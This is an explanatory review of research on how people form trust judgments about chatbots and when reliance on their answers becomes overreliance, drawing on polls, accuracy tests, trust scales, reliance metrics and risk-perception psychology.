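# How the public forms trust judgments about chatbots and what predicts overreliance

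## What people judge when they trust a chatbot

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to look up facts, draft letters and get advice on health, money or the law. Hardly any users can inspect how a chatbot produced its answer, and many know too little about the subject to check it. Psychologists, pollsters and researchers in human–computer interaction study how people decide whether to believe these answers and what leads some to accept false ones.

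Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has hurt his back. The pharmacy is closed, so he asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. He should not take it without medical advice, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. But the chatbot replies, in two tidy paragraphs, that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm.

Someone who asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen with another drug may hold three separate views. He may have a view of AI's effect on society, perhaps that it will destroy jobs and flood the internet with lies. He may have a view of this chatbot in general, which has helped him with recipes and letters for a year. He also has to decide whether to trust its answer about these two drugs. He can consistently be gloomy about AI, think well of the chatbot and doubt the answer, so it is a mistake to use a poll about AI's future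 to predict who will take the ibuprofen.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The company then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies. When the man sends his question, the model builds a reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. Nearly all of the training text is grammatical, so the reply will be too. It is less reliably true, because the training text may contain little on the question, contradict itself, or predate a change in the facts. The model will still produce a plausible sentence, with a drug name, a dose and a sensible-sounding caveat. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues warn in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*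 that such fluency can hide uncertainty. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which helps, though a search can also return an old page.

Chatbots' error rates vary by subject. Voting rules are a useful test because they have official answers that change. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots, with web search available, 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 29% of the replies were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. About 16% had the core right but left out something a voter needed, 6% gave rules or dates from an earlier election, and 6% were plainly wrong. Two replies gave the wrong date for Election Day. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and the worst, Meta's Muse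 Spark, 61%. The average across all six was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

The researchers count only the outdated and inaccurate replies, 12% of the total, as liable to mislead voters in a way that matters. That looks like a minimum, because under their own coding rules an "incomplete" reply could also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. In other respects the test was hard, since they picked states with recent or disputed rule changes, asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. The 29% figure therefore applies to difficult voting questions and the free models of mid-2026, and is not the chance that the man's drug answer is wrong. But De la Fuente and colleagues also saw no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy, so a long row of links under his answer is weak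 evidence that it is correct.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on a chatbot when its answer might be wrong. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Trustworthiness* is how far the chatbot deserves that trust, given how often and how badly it errs. A chatbot that gets one drug question in ten wrong is less trustworthy than one that gets one recipe in ten wrong, because a bad drug answer could put someone in hospital. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting the chatbot's answer or doing what it recommends.

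The man trusts the chatbot if he is willing to accept its answer. He relies on it when he takes the pill. He also overrelies on it, because the answer is false and a call to an out-of-hours pharmacist would have corrected it.

Trust and reliance often go together, but people can have either without the other. Yankouskaya and colleagues cite research on automation in which people kept using a system they judged untrustworthy because they had no alternative, and other research in which people held back from a system they recognised as trustworthy because they were slow to trust anything. Many chatbot users also lack an alternative. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past year, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% (38% of those under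 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Some of these people may act on a chatbot's answer without trusting it much.

### What a survey can show, and what takes an experiment

A survey with a properly drawn sample shows how common an opinion or a reported habit is, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. In the same poll, 69% of those who had used AI for advice on physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This gap has at least two possible explanations. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it. One round of interviews cannot separate the two. The pollsters also could not know whether the chatbots had given these people correct answers. Some 58% of the physical-health users said they later followed up with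 a doctor or other provider, but they may have gone to check the answer or had an appointment anyway.

Small differences in wording also change survey results a great deal. PBS reported on a Gallup poll in which only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, while 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. That is half the level of trust KFF found among what look like similar users. Gallup offered a neutral answer, and KFF's 69% includes people who chose only "a fair amount". This probably explains a good part of the gap, and is a reason to be suspicious of any single percentage for "trust in AI".

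In an experiment, researchers give people questions with known answers and show them a chatbot's replies, some of which are deliberately wrong. They randomly assign people to different versions, such as a chatbot with a confident tone and one with a hesitant tone, and count how often each group adopts the wrong replies. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the tone. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants are often paid volunteers answering questions they don't care about, and their health doesn't depend on the answers. An experiment can therefore show that a confident tone raises reliance without showing how often people accept false answers at home.

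Asking people whether they check a chatbot's answers may be unreliable, partly because they may not know. Someone could sincerely tell a pollster that he always checks medical answers because he remembers the times he did and forgets the times he didn't. People also get little feedback on the errors they missed. In May, KFF (2026) found that 56% of adults said they were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health information at least monthly and 51% among everyone else. Practice may have taught frequent users to spot errors, or it may equally have made them comfortable. The poll can't settle this because it didn't test their ability. Even self-reports of checking are scarce. In the questionnaire published by KFF (2026), the questions about how often people verify what they have read cover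 only social media.

### Wide use, low hopes

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use a chatbot | Expect a positive effect on society | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
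|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 30% | 48% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 32% | 39% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 31% | 38% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| All adults | 49% | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |

In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard of chatbots. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. The older wording should include anyone who had tried ChatGPT even once, so the change probably doesn't explain the rise in use. The 16% who expect a positive effect don't include the 31% who expect equal amounts of good and bad. Americans are a little less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 23% expecting a positive one and 31% a negative one.

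Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and have the most negative view of AI. These are group averages, but they are high enough that some of the users must also be pessimists. Even if every optimist under 30 uses a chatbot, another 52% of the age group use one without expecting AI to benefit society overall. At least 14% use one and expect AI to harm society.

Some of the tension may be only apparent, because the two questions are about different things. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots. Others named robots and science fiction, images and videos, or search engines. Someone who pictures a science-fiction robot and predicts that the next 20 years will be bad has given no opinion on whether ChatGPT can convert ounces to grams. But people also use chatbots for more serious matters, and 42% of the chatbot users in the Pew sample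 had sought medical advice from one.

Doubts about the companies behind the technology are just as strong. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that in KFF's May survey of 2,480 adults, which CNN shared, 69% trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. In the same survey, 56% felt able to tell true from false in AI health information, so at least a quarter of respondents must distrust the companies yet trust themselves to judge the companies' output.

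Surveys outside the United States come closer to showing use and distrust of AI in the same person. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 50% of Britons admitted to using AI tools that they do not fully trust, compared with an average of 63% across 32 countries. Few people fully trust anything, so this is easy to admit. But 74% of Britons also said they did not trust AI output enough to use it without checking. These figures don't show whether they do check. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets about news and found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users in that survey trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Clicking a link is only one way to check, and the two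 surveys covered different populations, so the 74% and 4% are not directly comparable. Together, they are weak evidence that people check less than they think they should.

### Measuring trust with a questionnaire

National polls usually spend one question on trust. Psychologists prefer several, because a single answer picks up a lot of noise. Yankouskaya and colleagues built a scale of this kind, PT-LLM-8, for what they call perceived trustworthiness: a user's judgment of the chatbot's qualities, as distinct from the user's own willingness to rely on it. They took eight dimensions from TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models, and wrote one item for each. Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", where the primary LLM is the chatbot a person uses most, and the user rates each from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The eight endings concern whether the chatbot will

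- give accurate, reliable information;
- keep personal data secure;
- answer fairly and without bias;
- avoid harmful content;
- perform well across topics;
- explain how it arrives at its responses;
- use feedback to correct errors;
- comply with the law.

The last item replaced "machine ethics" in the original framework, which the researchers thought ordinary users could not judge.

They tested the scale on 752 British users with an average age of about 29, recruited online in 2025. People's answers to different items rose and fell together closely (Cronbach's alpha was 0.90, where 1 is the maximum), and the analysis supported a single underlying factor, so researchers can report one overall score. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), for example, sums eight such ratings into a trust score between 0 and 80.

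A single factor is convenient but a little odd, because users can sometimes notice a wrong answer but can't see how a company stores their data. If ratings of accuracy and privacy still move together, one plausible explanation is that people have a general good or bad impression of their chatbot and base all eight ratings on it. The total can also hide differences that matter for a given decision. Someone who rates accuracy 10 and privacy 2 gets the same total as someone who rates accuracy 2 and privacy 10, other ratings being equal, but only the first has much reason to believe what the chatbot says about ibuprofen.

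Other scales divide trust differently. De Duro and colleagues, in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), wrote half of their initial eight items to capture feelings towards the chatbot and half to capture reasoned confidence in it. They call the second dimension "reliance", although it consists of questionnaire answers, not user behaviour. The wording of PT-LLM-8 blurs its distinction between the chatbot's qualities and the user's attitude, because statements about the chatbot's qualities begin with "I trust".

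Yankouskaya and colleagues checked their scale against other self-reports of personality, chatbot skill and use. They included only people who used a chatbot often or depended on one, so the scores describe committed users' general view of their usual chatbot. The man with the bad back might rate his chatbot 30 or 60 out of 80 and take the ibuprofen either way. He might also have told Pew that AI will be bad for society. Why would someone that wary of AI accept its answer?

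## When reliance becomes overreliance

A person may accept a chatbot's answer because its earlier answers were usually right. A year of sound recipes and letters is a reason to expect sound answers, and nobody has time to check everything. Most reliance on chatbots probably does no harm, and a lot of it is sensible, so researchers need a way to identify the reliance that is a mistake.

*Overreliance* is accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong and the user could have done better by rejecting or checking it. The man with the bad back meets both conditions when he takes the ibuprofen. *Underreliance* is rejecting an answer that is right and would have helped. He would have underrelied if the chatbot had correctly warned him against ibuprofen and he had taken it anyway.

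Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as something people do, usually without meaning to. In one of their examples, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up. The paper's definition is broader than the one above because it also covers letting a chatbot make decisions it shouldn't. This kind of overreliance is much harder to count because people disagree about which decisions a chatbot shouldn't make.

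### Heavy use, attachment and automation bias

How often people use a chatbot doesn't determine whether they overrely on it. A programmer who asks a chatbot fifty questions a day but tests all the code it writes may never overrely, while someone who asks one question a month may overrely on the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from *overdependence*, a lasting habit of substituting the AI for one's own judgment. Overdependence can weaken skills even if the chatbot's answers are good. Emotional dependence, by contrast, is an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot as a companion or source of comfort, and it need not involve any false answer.

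*Cognitive offloading* is handing mental work to a tool, such as adding up a bill on a calculator. It becomes overreliance only if the result is wrong and the user could have caught the error. Some psychologists use the stronger term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any thought.

Automation bias is one explanation of overreliance. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A user who thinks hard about an answer and is still fooled has overrelied without showing this bias. The definition covers both errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Errors of omission can be just as dangerous. *Automation bias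 in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when their software failed to raise an alert than participants with no software did. A chatbot that lists the side effects of ibuprofen but leaves out bleeding could mislead users in the same way.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a user asks a hundred questions of a source that is right 99% of the time. She accepts every answer, including one false one that a check would have exposed. By the definition above, she has overrelied once, but it seems harsh to call her careless.

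In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that the usual way of grading reliance is flawed. This *outcome-graded* approach counts reliance as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right and inappropriate if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose two people apply for loans with identical details, and an AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Under outcome grading, a lender who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately for one applicant and inappropriately for the other, even though he couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. By this standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in cases where the AI turns out to be wrong.

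Outcome grading is useful for finding the errors that users accepted, and strategy grading for finding which users were unreasonable to accept them. A user can overrely without being at fault, much as a careful driver can have an accident. However, comparing the AI's accuracy with the person's leaves out the option of checking the answer, which chatbot users often have. Someone who knows nothing about drugs should prefer the chatbot's opinion to his own, but he may do better still by calling a pharmacist.

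The other hard case is a user who could not have done better alone. Suppose the man already believed that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, and the chatbot agreed with him. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three ways of classifying this event. Ten studies used a traditional scheme, which counts it as overreliance because he followed a wrong answer. Ten used a scheme that leaves it out because the advice didn't change his mind. The other two used a scheme with a separate category for it, "detrimental reliance". Comparing overreliance rates across these studies is therefore risky.

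Under the definition used here, the man has still overrelied, because he could have done better by phoning someone, even though he couldn't have done better alone. A traveller who needs a chatbot to translate a platform sign, with nobody to ask and a minute before her train leaves, has no such option. If the translation is wrong, she will miss her train, but she hasn't overrelied. The problem is that the chatbot isn't trustworthy enough, and advice to be more careful would not have helped her. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) allows for such cases by comparing the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached unaided, and by treating some outcomes as benign.

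### Follow rates on right and wrong answers

The simplest measure is the *follow rate*, the share of the answers seen that a user adopts. Researchers should calculate it separately for right and wrong answers, because the rate for wrong answers alone doesn't show how well a user tells the two apart. Suppose Anna and Ben each see 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Anna adopts 76 of the right answers (95%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%), while Ben adopts 24 of the right answers (30%) and 6 of the wrong ones (30%). Ben is equally likely to adopt a right answer and a wrong one, whereas Anna is somewhat more likely to adopt an answer if it is right. She adopts 10 more wrong answers than Ben and 52 more right ones. Whether that leaves her better off depends on how much harm the errors do and on what Ben already knew.

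A combined score can hide overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the combined score.

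In the prescribing experiment, correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. If those effects stayed the same however often the software was wrong, it would reduce the total number of errors as long as it was wrong less than about 40% of the time. The 86.6% increase alone therefore doesn't show whether the software does more harm than good. Even if it reduced errors overall, some patients would still get bad prescriptions because of it.

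Follow rates can overstate a chatbot's influence because they include cases where the user already agreed with it. A user who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will "follow" a chatbot that says so. To account for this, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. They can then calculate a *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. This measure still counts switches to correct and incorrect answers alike.

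### The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the switch fraction into two measures. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers exclude cases in which the first answer matches the advice. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the participant switches to the advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant keeps the first answer.

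Suppose a user answers 100 questions, and in 40 of them either he or the chatbot is right at the start, but not both.

| User's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Cases | Switches | Holds firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 6 (underreliance) | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 (overreliance) | 3 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |

He switches in 80% of cases when the chatbot is right and in 70% when it is wrong, so he hardly distinguishes good advice from bad. The 80% figure alone would look like good judgment.

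The same comparison casts doubt on a conclusion in the original paper. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 paid participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72, and they inferred that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But a self-reliance of 0.72 means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%). They mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI said. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time. The gap was somewhat wider, but only the rise in switching to right advice was statistically significant, and only barely.

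*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a paradox in published experiments that the invented user in the table also illustrates. He is right in 27 of the 40 disputed cases but would have been right in 30 if he had always followed the chatbot, which suggests that he relies on it too little. Yet he makes more errors by accepting bad advice (7) than by rejecting good advice (6), which suggests that he relies on it too much.

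Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well he chooses when to follow it. They define the right level of reliance as how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI, and overreliance as following it more often than that. If the user had enough information to judge every case perfectly, he should have followed the chatbot in 30 of the 40 cases. He followed it in 31. Even if he had otherwise chosen perfectly, following it that one extra time would have meant one fewer correct answer. He lost the other 12 by following the chatbot in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this did little damage compared with their failure to tell its good answers from its bad ones, so a general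 warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them.

The rate of overreliance also depends on the denominator. The user's seven acts of overreliance are 70% of the cases in which he started right and the chatbot was wrong, but 7% of all 100 questions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI systems misled teams answering questions in 1.7% of the cases in which the teams were right at first. The wording suggests that those cases include ones in which the AI was also right. If so, the different denominator explains some of the contrast with other experiments.

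Above all, the two ratios can only be calculated if people give their own answer before they see the advice. Ordinary chatbot users don't do this, since they tend to ask because they don't know. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before getting advice. This probably changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because committing to an answer makes people think. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that answering first may itself reduce overreliance, and can produce underreliance instead.

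Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's reply usually contains more than one claim to accept or reject. It may give a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose, and over a long conversation it also shapes what the user asks next. They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text the user keeps in the final version, tracking the chatbot's influence turn by turn, and recording whether users open the sources. For matters with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, they suggest judging reliance by results, so that a person who relies on the chatbot and fails to reach his goal counts as overreliant. This definition is too broad, because someone who follows good interview advice and loses the job to a stronger candidate has made no mistake. Their definition of underreliance requires that relying on the chatbot would have helped, so their definition of overreliance should require that the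 person would have done better without relying on it.

### When accepting without checking is reasonable

A check costs time and sometimes money, so it is worth making only if it is likely enough to prevent a bad enough error. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the user's expected loss is (1 − p) × L. A check removes a fraction d of it. Accepting the answer unchecked is therefore reasonable when

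(1 − p) × d × L < c.

Suppose a check always catches an error (d = 1), acting on an error loses the user 100 units, and a check uses 2 units. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 5 units on average, so the user should check. If it is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 1 unit on average, so she should accept the answer. The break-even point is 98%. A user who accepts a hundred answers from the 99% source can expect one error and a loss of 100 units, but checking them all would use 200.

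Even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time, the man with the bad back should still call a pharmacist. If a serious bleed counts as a loss of 10,000 on this scale, a call that catches every error prevents an average loss of 100, so it is worth making whether the effort counts as 2 or 50. He also needs to know how often the chatbot is right about drug interactions, and its record with recipes is a poor guide to that. Checks rarely catch every error, so d is usually below 1. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may catch few errors, while a pharmacist should catch most. The inequality also omits the benefit of learning from checks how often the chatbot errs. A user who never checks may never learn what p is, so an occasional check is worth more than the formula implies.

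When one step depends on another, small error rates add up. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip in a series of steps. If each of 30 steps is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole task is right only 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks during the task by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo spoiled work. In a test with 48 people, checking on this schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end.

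People do seem to respond to the effort and benefits of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 participants worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve, but made no difference in easy ones. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results support the direction of the inequality, though they don't show that people put the threshold in the right place. In ordinary use, checking depends only partly on the stakes. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check, while *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that checking depends mostly on the person.

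People can also misjudge p by ignoring what they knew before they asked. Mikhaylova and colleagues model overreliance as *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to judge a case on the evidence at hand and forget how common such cases are. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, here the AI's suggestion,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

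Suppose 1 in 100 people with certain symptoms has a disease, and a chatbot suggests that disease to 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 people with the symptoms, the chatbot will suggest the disease to 90 of the 100 who have it and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. A user who receives this suggestion therefore has about a 15% chance of having the disease (90 out of 585). If he thinks "it's 90% accurate, so I probably have it", he overestimates his risk about sixfold.

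This approach lets researchers judge the user's reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface that asks for the user's own estimate, shows the AI's suggestion and its reliability, and computes the combined probability, but they had not yet tested it. Base-rate neglect also can't fully explain overreliance. The man with the bad back might reason that common painkillers are usually safe, and that base rate would make him more willing to believe the false answer.

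### Do experiments create the overreliance they find?

In many experiments, researchers control how often the AI errs and set the error rate high. The model in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants received no specific information about the model's accuracy, had no obvious way to look anything up, and earned 12 cents per correct answer. A critic could say that this design creates overreliance, because participants bring a habit of following advice that serves them well in everyday life, and the researchers count that habit as a bias after deliberately making the advice less reliable.

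Participants who don't know the answer and can't check it could not have done better, so they haven't overrelied. When only pennies are at stake, even a quick check may not be worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and that 7 used a simulated AI. Experimenters can do better, as in a trivia experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), where people could choose to look up the answer instead of taking the model's.

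Planting more errors in an AI's answers doesn't automatically raise the rate of overreliance, because that rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. More errors give people more chances to accept one, but also more reason to become suspicious. A control group without AI can show whether people would have done better alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments in which people who had an AI's help did worse on the questions it got wrong than people who worked without it.

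Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether long series of tasks wear people out. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options while seeing an AI's prediction. The biographies were in ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks.

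Overreliance increased as participants worked through the tasks. In the single-sitting groups, the fitted share of participants who accepted the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. People also spent less time on each task. Fatigue could explain this, but so could people coming to trust an AI as they get used to it. The short sessions should have separated the two explanations but didn't. Participants in them were no less overreliant overall, and by one analysis they were more so. Many found the repeated sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have made the work any less tiring. Zhang and colleagues call the question open. Every participant saw one wrong prediction in five, so the experiment can't show whether a high error rate increases overreliance.

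*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes *automation complacency*, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, people in a flight simulation monitored the automation less efficiently when it was constantly and highly reliable. If chatbot users behave similarly, an experiment with errors in 20% of answers will underestimate the share of errors that people miss when only 1% of answers are wrong.

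As models improve and p rises, accepting answers unchecked becomes reasonable in more cases, and experiments with 20% or 50% errors become less like ordinary use. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable systems also make more convincing mistakes. Those are harder to spot, which would lower d unless the user checks with an independent source. A higher p and a lower d both reduce the value of a check, so sensible users will check less and accept a larger share of the wrong answers they see. A rise in that share is therefore not enough to show that people are growing careless.

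The total number of errors users accept can fall even as they accept a larger share of them. If a chatbot gets 200 answers in 1,000 wrong and users accept half of those, they act on 100 errors. If it gets 10 wrong and users accept every one, they act on 10. The harm will fall by less if people respond by asking about more serious things, because that raises L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Accuracy is also still far from 99% in some subjects. The best chatbot in the voting test by de la Fuente and colleagues was 89% accurate. With L = 100 and a fully reliable check, looking up the official rules would save up to 11 on average, compared with the 2 spent on checking.

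## How risk research explains lay judgments of AI

To decide whether the chatbot's answer is worth checking, the man with the bad back needs to know how often it is right about drugs and how much harm a wrong answer could do. He knows neither, so he relies on his impressions. Psychologists have studied such impressions since the 1970s, mostly by asking laypeople about nuclear power, pesticides and other technologies they can't inspect themselves. Four common explanations of trust in chatbots come from that research: dread, familiarity, perceived control and personal expertise.

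### Nine ratings of thirty hazards

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they accept, rather than inferring it from economic data on the risks people already tolerate. They had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, judge 30 activities and technologies. This study began the *psychometric paradigm*, in which laypeople rate many hazards on a fixed set of qualities and researchers then find which qualities explain the laypeople's judgments.

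Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. One group put the 30 items in order of the risk of dying from them, gave the safest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Another group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The average ratings for bicycles and nuclear power were:

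| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 1.82 | 5.08 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 3.14 | 4.39 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 2.22 | 3.59 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.29 | 2.47 |
| Control through skill or care | uncontrollable | controllable | 5.42 | 2.19 |
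| Newness | new | old | 6.42 | 3.73 |
| Scale of harm | kills people one at a time | kills many at once | 2.33 | 5.97 |
| Dread | people are calm about it | people dread it | 1.61 | 5.28 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 3.42 | 5.71 |

Nuclear power scored 64 for risk, motor vehicles 50 and bicycles 20. Car crashes kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, so the participants were judging more than the number of deaths. The nine qualities are meant to explain what else they considered.

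### How nine qualities become two factors

The researchers first average each rating over all participants, which gives a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each quality. Many of the columns overlap, so a hazard's rating on one scale can be a good guide to its rating on another. In the 2013 data, dread and severity had a correlation of 0.75 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), and the two knowledge scales had a correlation of 0.85.

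Factor analysis replaces overlapping columns of ratings with a few underlying scores, called factors. A quality's *loading* on a factor shows how closely the two are related. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two factors captured 84% of the variation in the averaged ratings, and that a third would have added only 6%. Hazards score high on one factor, *unknown risk*, if they are new, slow to do harm and poorly understood. They score high on the other, *dread*, if they are frightening, deadly, hard to control and able to kill many people at once.

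The two factors, dread and unknown risk, are the axes of a map. Bicycles rated lowest of all 30 items on the dread scale, and they are also old and well understood. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it.

The factors aren't fixed. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have repeatedly found a third, the number of people exposed. Control has also moved between the first two. In 1978 lack of control went mainly with newness and ignorance, with a loading of 0.83 on that factor and 0.24 on dread (ignoring signs). Later work by Slovic and his colleagues, including *Perception of risk* (1987), placed it with dread, and in 2013 it again went mainly with dread, at 0.88 and 0.34. Because the dread factor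 in this later work includes perceived control, a study of chatbot users has to measure dread and perceived control separately to tell them apart.

In the 2013 data, the two factors accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards. More dreaded hazards scored as riskier, as expected, but unknown hazards scored as less risky. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking scored highest, and people think they understand handguns and smoking very well. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine qualities into one model, controllable hazards scored as riskier than uncontrollable ones. That result deserves little weight, because nine overlapping predictors and 30 hazards give unstable estimates. But researchers can no longer safely assume that people fear whatever is new and beyond their control. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a long-standing critic of the paradigm, had already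 concluded from several decades of studies that novelty matters little.

### Liking the technology

None of the nine scales measures whether people like the technology. The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging risks and benefits from a general good or bad feeling, so things people like seem both useful and safe. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Alhakami and Slovic found that people who saw more benefit in a hazard saw less risk in it, and that this was linked to how strongly they felt about it. Finucane and colleagues confirmed the pattern and named the heuristic.

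Some evidence suggests that people's feelings about a technology come before their judgments of its risks and benefits. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes preliminary data from Alhakami and Slovic in which information meant to make technologies look more beneficial also made them look less risky. An advertisement that shows a chatbot planning a perfect holiday could similarly make its medical answers seem safer.

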